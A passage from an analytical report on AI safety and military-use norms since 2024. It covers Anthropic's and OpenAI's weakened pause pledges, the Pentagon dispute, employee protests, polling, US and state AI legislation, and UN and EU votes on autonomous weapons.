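National security had little to do with why the companies loosened their promises. Neither company said a foreign threat had made its promise too dangerous to keep. OpenAI's clause concerned the conduct of other developers. Anthropic mentioned national security only twice when it explained its new policy, both times in passing: once among the interests that should inform debate, and once in the quotation about help with protecting model weights.

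Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei over military use does not appear to explain Anthropic's change, although both came on 24 February. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on lawful uses, and those limits were not in the catastrophic-risk policy it revised. The revision was long enough that it was probably well under way before the meeting, and Amodei refused Hegseth's demand two days later.

Security arguments did have some indirect influence. Anthropic blamed a political climate that put competitiveness ahead of safety, and Trump had justified part of that policy by citing a race with adversaries. Anthropic's argument about foreign rivals later became more explicit. In June 2026 it argued that one lab's pause would only change who led the field, and that a credible slowdown needed labs in several countries to verify one another's restraint (Quartz, 2026). In November Amodei wrote that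 "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". However, he was arguing against a general halt, and Anthropic had dropped its own promise nine months earlier.

People who believe the United States is ahead of China also draw opposite conclusions from that belief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's view as that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Asked about AI's dangers in September, Trump said the country was leading China "by a lot" and would not be "putting on brakes". Security concerns have also given companies reasons for caution. One reason OpenAI paused in August was that it feared what its own model could do to other people's computers. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect the weights from theft.

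Competition between companies explains the change in the promises better than security pressure does. The argument that a less careful rival will win if we stop is used to justify a national race with China to AGI, but it applies equally to two companies in San Francisco. Anthropic and OpenAI would have been racing each other even if China had no AI industry, and a company can abandon a safety promise without any pressure from the Pentagon. Since a central safety norm weakened mainly because of competition, security pressure cannot be the whole cause of the wider trend. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report that covered both the retreat from safety pledges and the growth of military work, but the two may have different causes. The pause promises do not show that competition also explains the changes to military limits, where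 the government was a paying customer with demands of its own.

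## Support for the norms among employees, voters, legislators and other states

By late 2026, eight suppliers had accepted the Department of War's terms, and Anthropic and OpenAI had loosened their promises to pause. The torture prohibition survived a similar change in American policy because allies, courts and committees kept objecting. In the same way, AI safety norms have regressed only if the people and governments that upheld them have stopped. Since 2024, rules on dangerous AI in general have gained support among legislators. Limits on military use still have many supporters, but few of them have any power over the Pentagon.

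### Employees

Employee protests in 2018 made Google give up a Pentagon contract and adopt a list of AI uses it would refuse. Protests at Google since then have achieved much less. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its contract with the Israeli government. The next month nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but Google kept them.

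In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its cloud and AI services. Workers had protested for more than a year, but Microsoft acted after The Guardian reported that the unit was using the services to store Palestinians' phone calls.

The largest recent protest began in the last days of Anthropic's talks with the Department of War. An open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing to let the department use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The total was nearly 900 by 10 March,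 according to Fortune (2026), and it later approached 1,000.

The Decoder reports that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. Workers at Amazon and Microsoft also signed letters, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Employees of rival companies filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic in court, which Fortune called an unusual show of solidarity. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left the company over the controversy.

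None of this stopped a contract. OpenAI reached its agreement with the department on the day Axios counted the signatures, and Google extended its contract to classified networks two months later. The protest may still have influenced the terms. OpenAI's amendment of 2 March added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance, one of the two things the signatories had asked for, though outside critics were also demanding it.

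The protest at Google has shrunk relative to the size of the company. More than 3,000 people signed the 2018 letter, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees, or roughly 3.5%. In May 2026 a DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that an open letter to management had around 1,000 signatures. Alphabet then had more than 180,000 employees, so even if all the signatories worked there, they made up only slightly more than 0.5% of staff. Gizmodo reported in May 2018 that about a dozen employees had resigned over Maven, more than were reported to have left in 2026.

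Fewer signatures don't necessarily mean fewer objectors. One person Fortune interviewed said that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven affair, which made it harder to organise. The firings of 2024 also showed staff that they could lose their jobs for protesting. In Granovetter's terms, Google may have raised its employees' thresholds for joining a protest without changing their beliefs.

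The protesters' demands have clearly narrowed. In 2018 they asked Google to promise never to build warfare technology. The 2026 letter asked two companies to keep the same two limits as Anthropic, which had by then accepted almost every other military use. Many of the signatories may privately want more, but their public demand would still allow most military work.

### Voters

Most polls on the Anthropic dispute found more support for the company than for the Pentagon, by margins that depended heavily on the question. On 25 February, two days before Hegseth's deadline, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

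In a survey reported by ITIF (2026), 73% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans agreed that companies should be able to limit how their AI is used even if the government wants to use it differently. A second question offered a choice between letting companies ban uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons and requiring them to give the military full access for the sake of national security. Overall, 53% sided with the companies and 29% with the military. Among Democrats, 58% sided with the companies, compared with 43% of Republicans.

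The drop was larger among Republicans, which suggests that the security argument persuades some people, especially supporters of the president making it. But the two questions differed in several ways, so national security may not explain the whole drop. Among people who had heard of the dispute, 50% said penalising Anthropic was government overreach and 35% said it was necessary for national security. Republicans in that group sided with the government by 44% to 39%.

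Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* found, in a poll taken after the designation, that 42% of voters thought a company should have the right to decide how its technology is used, while 17% thought the military should be able to use any important American technology. Another 23% chose a middle option, in which the company and the military would compromise. But EMI-RS (2026), a market research firm, found opinion evenly divided between the two sides.

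People agree more when a poll asks about the uses themselves. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reported that three quarters of Americans supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, based on a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 adults on 6–8 March. The group campaigns for such limits, and its choice of questions may have raised the figure, but the result is consistent with the think tank's.

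Opposition to the weapons themselves is weaker. Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries, and described support for them as conditional. In survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that people became more willing to develop such weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Officials who want to loosen the limits can therefore persuade some voters by arguing that others are developing these weapons, even if many voters dislike them in the abstract.

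The public seems to want tighter surveillance law rather than company promises alone. Demand Progress, a campaign group, polled voters on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, an important legal basis for American spying. 37% did not want Congress to renew the act, and another 37% would renew it only with restrictions on buying personal data. Those purchases are one reason "any lawful use" is such a permissive standard.

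Voters pay less attention to AI "going rogue", the danger that pause promises were meant to address, than to other threats. In a survey of public fears by Anthropic, which has an interest in the subject, Americans mentioned it less often than crime, surveillance and terrorism.

These polls can't show whether opinion has changed since 2024, because they mostly measured reactions to one dispute in early 2026. They are evidence against the idea that Americans have come to accept the forbidden uses as normal, which McKeown described as the last stage of domestic regress.

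### Legislators

Congress has been more willing to ask the Pentagon for information about military AI than to restrict the technology. In 2023 a group of members proposed barring any spending on an AI system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Congress instead passed a declaration of policy in December 2024. It later required the Pentagon to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 but did not limit them.

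Congress has not passed the stricter bill that a Senate panel approved in the summer of 2026, or any statute restoring the two limits that Anthropic lost its defence contracts for keeping. In March, a bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate the designation, according to ARI. Some members have written critical letters, such as Warren's about the classified agreements, but these do not bind the department. Congress took about four years after 9/11 to pass the Detainee Treatment Act, so it is early to conclude that it will never act on military AI.

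Rules on dangerous AI in general have made more progress, beginning in the states. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its plan. A developer may still weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

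New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It will require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Trump had issued his order against state AI laws earlier that month, but it evidently did not deter her.

Members of Congress have since put forward three stronger federal proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them as they stood on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. States could keep their own stricter laws.

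| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; developers are liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties; the government may limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft; not law |

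The SAFE AI Act comes closest to replacing the promises that companies have dropped. A limit on the pace of development would apply to every American developer, which would remove Anthropic's objection to stopping alone. However, most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and the bill has only one Republican backer. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

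Even so, these proposals would require far more than anything in force in January 2024. Executive Order 14110 gave no official the power to block a model's release. The features that distinguish the three proposals all concern how companies build and release models. The proposals would leave the choice of targets and the use of purchased data in intelligence work to other laws.

### Paris and the military AI summits

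About 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a statement on AI in general at a summit in Paris in February 2025. It called for AI that is inclusive, sustainable, safe and trustworthy. The United States and Britain refused to sign. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The British government objected that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

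The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, though both had signed the Bletchley Declaration fifteen months earlier. The American refusal was a retreat, since Vance was rejecting the emphasis on safety itself, but Britain complained partly that the text included too little about serious risks. More countries signed in Paris than at Bletchley, but this does not show that the norm had become stronger, because the Paris statement had much less about catastrophic harm.

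The United States took a similar position at the United Nations a year later. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved a panel of 40 scientists to study AI's effects and risks, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, according to the Associated Press's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

A separate series of summits deals with responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

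This is the clearest sign of falling support among states. The 2026 text was more specific than the earlier ones, which may have put some governments off, but it was still not binding. Ruben Brekelmans, defence minister of the Netherlands, which had started the summits, made the security argument. He described governments at the summit as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries moved ahead.

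### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

In UN General Assembly votes, however, support has stayed high for the resolution on autonomous weapons that Austria has put forward every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | American position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | In favour in committee |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
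| 2026 | 163 in committee | – | – | Opposed binding rules in Geneva |

The first two rows come from Human Rights Watch (2024), and the third from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The figure for 2026 is from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It appears to be the committee vote from that autumn, since no earlier vote had the same total. Committee and full Assembly totals can differ by several votes, so small changes between years mean little.

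In 2025 the United States joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting against the UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution was hardly more demanding than the previous year's. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called the new text "a modest approach" and regretted that, unlike the 2024 resolution, it did not order further consultations. It did ask the states negotiating in Geneva to finish drafting elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation". Trump's government withdrew American support for talks, but the Biden administration had not wanted a treaty either. Human Rights Watch blamed American opposition in particular for the 2024 resolution's lack of a mandate to negotiate one.

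The United States also changed its vote on a broader resolution about military AI, from yes in 2024 to no in 2025. Its delegation said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Klare connects the change to Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI, but the delegation's stated reason was opposition to international control rather than a military threat.

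A third resolution demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and Britain and France joined the United States in voting no. All three governments had publicly committed themselves to human control in 2022, so their votes are poor evidence that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, also affirmed the principle of human control in November 2024.

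Fear of an enemy may better explain why Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in 2024. None of them is among the opponents or abstainers that Human Rights Watch (2024) lists for 2023. Ukraine was at war with Russia, and the others were close enough to worry about being next. Only Poland abstained again in 2025, so the six did not form a lasting bloc. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the Russian threat. That decision is a much closer match for norm regress than anything they have done on AI.

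Most of the detailed work on autonomous weapons takes place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Forty-two states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate from a draft text. A year later, an expert group with all 128 states agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

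The member states met in November 2026 to decide what to do with it. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

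The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The mandate also avoids the word "negotiate" and leaves open whether the result will be binding. Rauf thinks supporters of a treaty may eventually write one elsewhere, as governments did for cluster bombs in 2008 through the Oslo Process.

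These records show no general decline in what Schmidt and Sikkink call concordance, the belief that a rule is legitimate. Many states want a stronger rule than the one that existed in 2023. India opposed the resolution in 2023, abstained in 2024, and did neither in 2025. But a government gives up very little by voting for more discussion, and most of the 164 supporters are unlikely to build advanced autonomous weapons soon. As with land mines, the rule needs support from the countries that make the weapons, and the United States, Russia and Israel oppose it.

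Third-party reactions, the second dimension, have been milder than reactions to American torture. European governments delayed troop deployments over American treatment of prisoners, and European courts convicted American agents. On AI, most American allies have only voted differently from the United States. The sharpest criticism of Washington at the Geneva talks came from campaigners, and the best-documented objections to the Pentagon's contract terms have come from Americans. Foreign governments also have less to object to, since a contract clause harms nobody until someone uses the system it covers.

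### Europe's military exemption

The European Union has passed the strongest binding rules on advanced AI, but they do not cover systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

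The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a developer that offers a model to European businesses must follow the rules for that model even if an army also buys it. A system made only for such purposes, like Claude Gov, which is made for American security agencies, would probably fall outside the Act. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, human rights and democracy also leaves out national defence.

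European negotiators had settled the main terms of the Act by December 2023, so the exemption did not result from the security pressures since 2024. The EU's founding treaties also already left national security to each member state. European governments were willing to regulate dangerous AI while exempting their armed forces before any American company rewrote its policy. Several, including Austria, Belgium and Ireland, nevertheless want binding limits on autonomous weapons, but they are seeking those limits at talks in Geneva, where Russia or the United States can block them.
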